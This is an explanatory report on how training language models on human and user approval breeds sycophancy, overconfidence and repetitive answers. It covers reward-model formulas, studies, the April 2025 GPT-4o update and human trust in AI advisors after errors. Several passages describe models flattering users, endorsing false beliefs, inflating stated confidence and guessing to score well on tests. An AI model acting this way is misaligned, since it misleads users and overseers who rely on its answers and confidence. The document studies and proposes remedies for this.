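Many reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives every answer a score and predicts choices from the difference between scores:

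chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. With a lead of 0.69, the higher-scoring answer should win by odds of 2 to 1, and every further 0.69 doubles those odds.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step. After training, the chance of each answer is proportional to

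original chance × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes for high scores.

Suppose the grocery manager tells a chatbot that her strawberries are spoiling because of a new delivery lorry, when the real cause is a faulty fridge. The chatbot can agree with her or correct her. Raters compare each answer with a vague one that takes no side. They choose agreement over the vague answer 75% of the time, but choose the correction over it only 60% of the time, because some of them don't realise the correction is right.

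Raters approve of both answers, but they approve of agreement more reliably. The formula therefore predicts that agreement would beat the correction by 2 to 1, and gives it a score 0.69 higher. If the chatbot originally agreed 30% of the time and corrected her 70% of the time, training would change its behaviour as follows:

| Strength of training (β) | Chance that the chatbot agrees with her |
|---|---|
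| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 93% |

A moderate preference among raters can therefore become a nearly fixed habit in the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost disappears if the original model is confident in its knowledge, but this protection weakens as training gets stronger. A chatbot that agreed 1% of the time before this training would agree 2% of the time at a training strength of 1 and 24% at a strength of 5.

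Agreement can also beat most corrections and still score below their average. Suppose the chatbot has four equally common ways of correcting the manager. Raters prefer agreement to three of them 60% of the time, but prefer the fourth, which explains the fault clearly, to agreement 90% of the time. Agreement then scores 0.41 higher than each of the three weaker corrections and 2.20 lower than the clear one, which puts it about 0.25 below the average correction. Better-written corrections could therefore reduce sycophancy even if raters' tastes stayed the same.

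### Where a run of errors could enter

Raters usually judge a single answer before anyone knows how the advice turned out, so they can't react to a streak of errors. A streak can affect training only through later signals, such as a user's ratings over several weeks, whether she renews her subscription, or how often she comes back.

Even later ratings may not reflect the streak. If the grocery manager gives a thumbs-down to each of three wrong forecasts, the developer receives three bad ratings, just as it would if the errors had been months apart. The streak changes the feedback only if it makes her rate later forecasts more harshly, or if she leaves and the developer counts her departure against the system. If the developer uses only ratings, then after she leaves, its new ratings will come from the more satisfied users who stay.

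OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes signals of both kinds. The company has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It also tests new models on a small number of users before release and looks at their ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. A model that users abandoned after a run of visible errors could fail such a test if the test lasted long enough.

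None of the training studies described below followed users through a run of errors and then trained a model on whether they stayed. The closest evidence is about agreement with users. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI that gave them again. If people act on that willingness, a developer that trains a model for continued use will also train it to agree with users, whether or not users react to runs of errors.

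### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined whether people's choices between answers favoured sycophancy. They took pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, described each pair by 23 features, and estimated how well each feature predicted which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, so training on their choices encourages a model both to agree with users and to be truthful.

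Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models score answers that agree with a mistaken user higher than answers that correct the mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's first answer. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers received the higher average score.

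They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer was sycophantic more often on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and less often on the others. Selecting for approval therefore made answers more truthful on most questions. However, a model was more sycophantic overall after full reinforcement learning than before it.

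Some agreement is simply correct, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tried to separate it from sycophancy. They used an AI grader to judge both whether a user's claim was valid and how agreeable each answer was, in three collections of human choices:

| Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
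|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Visitors to a public comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two answers differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. Their breakdown supports the claim about concentration less well for Chatbot Arena, where the gap in favour of agreeable answers was 14 percentage points for valid factual claims but 23 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. For the same invalid claims in Community Alignment, people favoured the less agreeable answers by 2 points.

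A weak preference for agreement can have a large effect. If agreement beat correction 59% of the time in the strawberry example, training at a strength of 5 would raise the chatbot's rate of agreement from 30% to about 72%. This calculation shows only what could happen if nothing else affected the scores, and real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and much else. Reward models may add to the problem, since *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) warns that they can turn faint patterns in human choices into much stronger preferences.

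### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout began on a Thursday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

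The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. Because OpenAI released them together, it's unclear how much of the harm came from the ratings.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward model will favour agreement more if the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, since they will tend to prefer answers that share their own misconceptions. ChatGPT's users judge answers to their own prompts when they rate its replies, which is a reason to be especially wary of those ratings.

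User approval also affected the decision to release the update. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

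In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Longer-term signals might expose flattery that people come to regret, but they could also bring unfair reactions to a run of errors into training. A developer that rewarded continued use would need to know whether people left because the model had become worse or because it had made several errors in a row by chance.

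Models can also become more sycophantic without further training. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar effect in 14 models by placing a profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points.

### Confidence over hedging

Training on user approval can reward a confident tone as well as agreement. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers from a standard test of reward models. One copy of an answer had a high score, between 7 and 10, and an identical copy had a low one, between 0 and 3. The reward models they tested consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad.

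Before training on human preferences, the language models in the study stated a fairly wide range of confidence levels. After training, they rated their confidence in most answers near the top of the scale, although they were still often wrong.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024. Reward model datasets also rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so the preference for a 9 over a 2 probably did not come from raters who had seen such numbers. It may have carried over from a preference for confident wording. The review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference.

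Developers' own tests also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing an answer that has only a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

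This cause is separate from user approval. A developer could stop using ratings altogether and still produce a model that guesses, if it chose its training methods by their results on such tests. The consequences for an overseer are similar, however. The model's guesses look as certain to her as its well-supported answers, so she can't tell which errors she should have expected given its uncertainty.

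### Typical answers and uniform answers

People also seem to prefer text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and used a language model without preference training to estimate how typical each answer was. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful.

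*Verbalized Sampling* shows mathematically why a small bias can make a model repetitive. If several answers are equally good, training raises each one's original probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model originally tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. A power of 2 raises the most common joke's share to 66%, and a power of 5 raises it to 92%.

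Some of this preference may not be a bias. When two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may also be clearer, and a rater who preferred it for its clarity would be judging helpfulness properly.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

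Two answers to the same request will have a lot in common whatever they say, though. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. In the paper's own data, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. Neither team collected human answers, so it isn't clear how much more repetitive the models are than people would be.

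Human ratings only partly explain the loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The same training methods led to different losses of variety depending on the data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) links a related failure to training models to follow instructions. When researchers asked models trained this way to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of the replies gave the same option.

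In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers. The more important finding for advice may be that reward models matched people's ratings less well where people disagreed with each other, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A single reward score cannot show that different users want different things.

For example, suppose 70% of raters prefer a low-risk savings plan and 30% prefer a riskier one. If a chatbot recommended each plan half the time before training, training at a strength of 3 would make it recommend the low-risk plan 93% of the time, even to people whom the riskier plan would suit better. This is a form of *consensus-pleasing advice*, which leans toward what the user or most people already believe. The advice would look cautious here only because most raters preferred low risk. If 70% had preferred the riskier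 plan, training would have favoured that plan just as strongly.

Giving everyone the same answer does no harm when a question has one correct answer and the model gives it, but it matters more when nobody knows the answer. If every grocery manager in a city gets the same forecast and it is too low, all of them will run short of strawberries in the same week, and none can borrow from another.

### Why approval does not always favour caution

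These effects can lead to different advice. Suppose two managers have the same sales data, but one is convinced she will sell 90 crates of strawberries and the other is convinced she will sell 110. A sycophantic advisor would recommend 90 to the first and 110 to the second. An advisor that favoured typical answers would give both the same figure. An advisor trained to sound confident might recommend 90 or 110 without mentioning the other.

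An advisor would be giving low-variance advice only if it recommended 100 to both. The evidence doesn't show that training on approval generally produces such advice. Dietvorst and Bharti found that many people prefer a method with a better chance of being almost exactly right, even if its errors vary more.

Recent models also show that developers have not settled on making them cautious. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, in which a model can decline to answer. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, its *hallucination rate* is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining.

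In November 2025, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38 percentage points lower, at about 50%, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's models changed similarly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Both developers had moved towards caution, but their newer models still guessed on about half of these questions.

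How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer matters to an overseer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the remaining 40, the first guesses wrongly 10% of the time and the second 50%, and both otherwise decline to answer. The first gives 4 wrong answers and declines 36 questions, so about 6% of its answers are wrong. The second gives 20 wrong answers and declines 20, so 25% of its answers are wrong. A user of the first model would hardly ever see a run of errors, but she would often get no answer and might abandon the model for that reason instead.

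A low rate doesn't make a model good. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The rate also doesn't measure calibration, and the figures don't show whether user approval, test scores or a deliberate choice by the developer produced the differences.

### Changing the reward

The most direct remedy for sycophancy is to subtract points for it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the strawberry example, that penalty is 0.69, equal to the lead that raters had given agreement, and the chatbot would keep agreeing 30% of the time. They did not test this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic.

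The penalty depends on a detector that identifies when a user is wrong and when an answer endorses the mistake. Strong training may lead the model to wording that pleases users without triggering the detector. The penalty also only keeps sycophancy from increasing, so a model that was already sycophantic would stay that way.

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the reward for confidence. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

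new reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Suppose the recent average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence but 0.6 at 20%, so the model receives more reward by stating low confidence in its weaker answers.

On a set of school mathematics problems, the retrained reward model reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in one small language model by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary training, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Neither method requires anyone to know the correct answers. This makes them easier to use but also limits them, because they teach a model to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with users, the language model could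 learn to agree with them confidently.

A developer that knows the outcomes can score stated probabilities directly. One common rule sets the penalty as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a forecast has an 80% chance of coming true, stating 80% gives an average penalty of 0.16, while stating either 60% or 100% gives 0.20. An advisor scored this way does best by reporting its probabilities honestly, as did the consultant whose client committed in advance to judging forecasts by their errors.

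Kalai and colleagues propose a simpler approach for tests, in which the instructions state a confidence target and the penalty for wrong answers is large enough that guesses below the target lose points on average. For a target t, the penalty is t ÷ (1 − t) points, so with a 90% target each wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with 80% confidence in its answer would lose a point on average by giving it, so it should answer "I don't know". With 95% confidence, it would gain half a point on average by answering.

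Some published rankings now include penalties of this kind. Artificial Analysis adds a point for a correct answer on AA-Omniscience and subtracts one for a wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that the firm's overall index gives a weight of 10% to factual accuracy and 5% to not hallucinating. Developers who want to rank high on that index have some reason to train their models to decline to answer when unsure, but more reason to improve the models' knowledge.

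Scoring by outcomes offers little help with career advice or a disagreement between friends. There, developers still depend on someone's judgment of the answer.

Using another AI system as the judge doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with automated judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony, which they had picked as likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. When the researchers picked values at random, the effects went in both directions.

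Developers can also change which human choices they use. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative raters and checking the data for groups of examples in which people reward agreement with mistaken claims. The small gap in Community Alignment suggests that this could help, although its raters, questions and instructions all differed from those of the other datasets. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that developers often don't think to mention sycophancy when instructing raters, and that such biases are harder to detect than a preference for long answers.

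*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* addresses uniform answers by changing the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. It argues that the usual penalty makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. Models trained with the altered penalty gave more varied answers, represented a wider range of views, and did better on hard problems when allowed several attempts.

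Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability attached to each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one answer at a time. The probabilities may not be what helps, since in tests reported in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the method did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. A manager who wants to know how uncertain next week's sales are could start by asking for several plausible figures instead of one.

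## Showing track records and stating uncertainty

Developers can also tell the overseer more about the advisor without changing the advice. The grocery system's supplier could publish its accuracy, list the products it forecasts badly, attach a probability to each forecast or show that the system has improved. Any of these might stop the manager from dropping a good system after three misses, but might also keep her using a bad one.

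A remedy that makes people follow more advice does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. Suppose a new display persuades someone to follow a chatbot on ten yes-or-no questions where she would otherwise have overruled it. If the chatbot is right on 75% of such questions, she will average 7.5 correct answers instead of 2.5. If it is right on 40%, she will average 4 instead of 6. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared ways of presenting an AI's advice and found that the presentation affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished its correct advice from its mistakes. People who followed it more also made better decisions, but only because the AI was right on 75% of trials.

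### A stated accuracy figure

A rational user who is shown an advisor's accuracy figure should know what to expect before she sees the advisor work, and should be slower to change her mind after a few errors. She also needs to know her own accuracy to decide whether to follow the advisor.

People sometimes respond to the presence of an accuracy figure more than to its size. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with a model's help. Telling them the model's accuracy made them trust its predictions more, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than tossing a coin. When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency, such as five right out of ten, stating 50% accuracy had almost no effect on trust.

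*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a system's accuracy easier to understand. But people who understood it better did not necessarily rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how long a model's stated accuracy keeps influencing people once they have seen its results. In their first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in 40 speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. They made each prediction alone, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier cases, and others read nothing about its accuracy. The figures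 were all true because Yin and colleagues had built a model with each level of accuracy. They then chose 40 events on which all four models made the same predictions.

People told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people told 60%, 70% or nothing. Halfway through, everyone saw how many of the first 20 events they and the model had predicted correctly. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before people saw these results and about 1.4% afterward.

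### The advisor's record beside one's own

The screen in that experiment showed people how the model's accuracy compared with their own, which is the comparison a rational overseer needs. The model had been right on 80% of the first 20 events, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done as well. In every group, people's final answers agreed with the model more often in the second half, even among those who had been told to expect 95% accuracy and had just learned that the model fell well short. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model with themselves rather than with its advertised accuracy.

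Since nearly everyone was less accurate than the model, following it more should have improved most people's results. The evidence that the screen caused the rise is weaker, because every participant saw the screen. People might also have relied on the model more as they got tired or used to the task.

This looks very different from the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, where most people who saw both records still bet on themselves. Those participants made one binding choice, whereas people in the speed-dating task could accept the model's help on one event and refuse it on the next.

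A later experiment by Yin and colleagues comes close to testing what happens after bad luck. Its 1,042 new participants saw the model get 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 events right. Everyone then saw the same predictions for the other 20 events, and 80% of them were correct. People who had seen a worse record followed these predictions less, whether the model's stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

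They did not necessarily overreact. A model whose true accuracy is 80% has about a 1% chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 cases right, and for a model whose true accuracy is 90%, the chance is about 1 in 17,000. Someone who had read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw it get 55% of cases right therefore had good reason to think that the 90% figure did not apply to these cases.

An inflated accuracy figure may also make people undervalue a model that is still better than they are. In another of the experiments, some people read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it get 55% right and did even worse themselves. Comparing the two records should have led them to follow the model more, but they did not follow it significantly more. A supplier that advertises its best result may therefore benefit less when people later compare the model's record with their own.

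Yin and colleagues warn that people may distrust an accurate model because of its first few predictions, and they recommend showing how uncertain an accuracy estimate from a small sample is. A screen showing 11 correct predictions out of 20 could also show that the model's long-run accuracy might plausibly be from about 34% to 74%.

People also seem to need some experience before they can use this kind of information. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao had people forecast stock prices with an algorithm's help. Without a practice stage, participants relied about equally on good and poor algorithms.

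### Feedback after every case

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) found that people relied more on an AI's estimates when they saw the outcome after every case. They would have relied on it less if visible errors generally drove people away from better advisors. In two experiments, 1,511 participants estimated the chance that each of 12 couples from speed-dating events would want a second date, then went through the couples again with the AI's estimates and could revise their own. Some learned what each couple had decided before moving on to the next.

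Feedback raised the average weight of advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. It improved accuracy much less, reducing participants' errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, and the second reduction could have been due to chance. Explanations of how the AI had reached its estimates had no reliable effect on the weight of advice.

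Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap partly to more extreme reactions. With feedback, people went beyond the AI's estimate 21% of the time, compared with 8% without feedback, and moved away from the estimate 7% of the time, compared with 3%.

Giving a more extreme answer than the AI's estimate could lower a person's error on the researchers' main measure, the average distance between the final estimate and the outcome. If the AI correctly estimates a 70% chance of a second date, repeating its estimate gives an average error of 42 points, while answering "100%" gives an average error of 30. However, the researchers paid people according to squared error, which makes 70% the best answer.

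Individual bad experiences did reduce reliance. When participants had moved towards the AI's estimate and the outcome showed that their own first estimate had been better, they tended to give the AI less weight on the next couple, and their next error tended to be larger. These results come from exploratory analyses, but they fit what Lin found among people who decided repeatedly whether to use an algorithm. An error can reduce reliance temporarily without ending it, as long as people keep seeing the advice and its results.

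Feedback can also protect people from bad advice, as it did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues with an advisor that was always wrong. A developer that hid individual errors to keep people from abandoning a good advisor would also make a bad one harder to detect.

### Why a summary might protect a good advisor

An overseer who checks results often will see a good advisor look bad more often. Suppose the grocery manager compares her system's recent accuracy with the 65% she usually achieves. If the system has a true accuracy of 80% and its errors are independent, its chance of looking no better than she is depends on how many forecasts she counts:

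| Forecasts in the summary | Chance that the system gets 65% or fewer right |
|---|---|
| 8 | 20% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 100 | About 1 in 3,000 |

A summary also leaves out the order of the errors, so the manager can't see whether they came in a run. It includes correct forecasts that she may have forgotten, and it can show her own errors alongside the system's.

The same features make a summary dangerous when the system has broken, because three misses hardly change a long record. The manager would be better able to judge whether the misses were due to chance or a fault if she saw separate figures for the whole record and for recent weeks, along with how often a working system would have a run of errors as bad as the latest one.

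This argument for summaries is based on arithmetic, because neither Yin and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned people to see either a summary or each result. Reliance rose in both studies, but they differed in too many ways to show which kind of feedback works better. A direct test would give everyone the same advisor with the same run of errors, show half of them each result and the other half only a summary, and compare how many in each group stopped using it. It would also need a second advisor that really did break, to check whether people who saw only the summary kept using that one too long.

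### Strengths and weaknesses

An average can hide large differences between tasks. Suppose two-thirds of the grocery system's forecasts are for packaged food, where it is right 90% of the time, and the rest are for fresh fruit, where it is right 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 80%. The manager is right 60% of the time on packaged food and 75% on fruit, for an average of 65%. If she knows only the averages, she should follow the system every time and will be right 80% of the time. If she knows the breakdown, she can follow it for packaged food, use her own judgment for fruit and be right 85% of the time.

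The breakdown also changes what she can infer from a run of errors, as stated confidence does. Three misses in a row on fruit are much weaker evidence of a fault than three on packaged food, and they give her little reason to stop using the forecasts for packaged food.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of information with 272 people. Participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, using details such as age, education and occupation. Four groups also saw an AI's answer, which was right 80% of the time. One group saw only the answer, and another read about the 80% figure beforehand. A third saw the AI's confidence in each answer, and the fourth saw its accuracy both overall and for similar people. Everyone learned after each decision whether they had been right.

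The AI made eight mistakes. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the confidence and accuracy figures gave some warning of half of the mistakes and were misleadingly high for the other half. The table compares the odds of following the AI with the odds in the group that saw only its answers, after adjustment for age and practice scores:

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following the AI when it was right | When it was wrong and the figures gave warning | When it was wrong and the figures were misleading |
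|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and 80% figure | 79.6% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Answer and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 times | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 times | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

The 80% figure seems to have led people to follow the AI more often without making them better at judging when to follow it. It raised the odds of following the AI by about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right, although only the increase for correct answers was statistically significant. Behzad and colleagues conclude that any information about the AI's performance helps, but people shown this figure did not score significantly better than people working alone.

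Information about individual cases did help people choose. The last two groups followed more of the AI's correct answers and fewer of the mistakes that came with a warning, and both scored significantly higher than people working alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when the figures were misleading. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 80%, so the net gain was small.

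Behzad and colleagues suggest that describing an AI's strengths and weaknesses guides trust slightly better than showing its confidence, but their data don't settle this. The group that saw descriptions and the group that saw confidence did not differ significantly in how they treated the AI's mistakes, and the confidence group had the higher average score.

A warning about an AI's weaknesses can also affect how people judge its individual predictions. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Before starting, one group learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the AI's prediction. Of the introductions tested, only this one reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's actual performance.

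Ventura and colleagues found no sign that ratings became more accurate with experience, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which lesions were cancerous. The study measured ratings rather than decisions, so it can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone make better choices about seeking or refusing treatment.

### Stated uncertainty

A forecast that states a probability can improve a decision before any error occurs. Suppose a road manager can spend $1,000 on salting the roads tonight and will lose $6,000 if they freeze unsalted. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above one in six. The manager can't tell from a forecast low of just above freezing whether that chance is 5% or 40%. If the forecast gives a 40% chance and the roads stay clear, the manager also has little reason to think the forecast was bad.

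In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide whether to salt roads based on temperature forecasts. Participants who received numerical uncertainty estimates made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who received only a predicted temperature. As the forecasts became less accurate, people with only the predicted temperature became reluctant to act on them. The uncertainty estimates reduced this reluctance but did not remove it.

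This is encouraging evidence that honest probabilities can keep people from dropping an advisor, and the experiment measured decisions as well as trust. But people are used to probabilities in weather forecasts. The experiment also varied the size of the errors rather than testing a run of errors that happened by chance.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought better of advisors who spoke confidently, but they did not dislike advice that gave a range or a numerical probability. When they chose between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. Users may therefore think less of an advisor who says "I'm not sure, but I think sales will rise" than of one who says "there is a 70% chance that sales will rise".

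The effect of stating uncertainty depends largely on whether people use it when it matters. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals with the help of a model's recommendations. Participants followed wrong recommendations on tasks that people mostly got right alone, even when told that the model was not confident. All four kinds of information about the system that the researchers tried made people trust its recommendations more.

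People may also give less weight to a model's confidence than to its track record. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) tested both together in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*. According to Ahn and colleagues' summary, the model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than its confidence did.

Chatbots usually convey confidence through wording. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made people more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to its real accuracy, and people got better at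 telling right answers from wrong ones.

That experiment measured people's beliefs about the answers, not whether they acted on them or returned to the model after a run of mistakes. The remedy also works only if the model's stated confidence is informative. A model that rates nearly every answer at 90%, a pattern Leng and colleagues found after preference training, would falsely reassure users and make its errors look worse when users discovered them.

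### Evidence that the advisor learns

People may forgive an error more readily if they expect the advisor to learn from it. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, found that people tend to avoid algorithms because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. Evidence that an algorithm learns made people more willing to trust and choose it.

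Reich and colleagues used two kinds of evidence that an algorithm could learn. In some studies, they showed participants performance figures that improved over time. In others, they changed the algorithm's name to one that suggested learning. In several of the studies, participants made choices with real consequences as well as rating their trust.

Improving figures can be a good reason to keep an advisor. If the grocery system was right 60% of the time in its first year, 70% in its second and 80% in its third, the manager should think its next forecast more likely to be right than one from a system that had stayed at 70%. A name that suggests learning is much weaker evidence, because it does not show how well the system forecasts or whether it is still improving. If the name alone leads people to use a system more, it will lead them to use poor systems more too.

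A chance run of errors followed by average results can also look like learning. Suppose a system with an unchanging accuracy of 80% misses three forecasts in a row and then gets eight of the next ten right. The supplier could present this as recovery from a mistake, although the system has only returned to its average. To claim honestly that the system has learned, the supplier needs enough forecasts to rule out chance, or a test of the old and new versions on the same cases.

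Watching a system improve does not always raise trust. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), some participants corrected an image-detection system's mistakes. Those who then saw its accuracy rise were more likely to agree that it was updating correctly than those who saw no change. But changes in accuracy had no significant effect on trust, and participants who corrected the system trusted it less than those who did not, regardless of how its accuracy changed. Having to correct the errors may have made participants notice them more.

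### Interventions pooled together

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on ways of reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations. At that size, there is about a 56% chance that a randomly chosen person who received an intervention would respond more favourably to the algorithm than a randomly chosen person who did not. Changes to the setting in which people used the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55 standard deviations, equivalent to a chance of about 65%.

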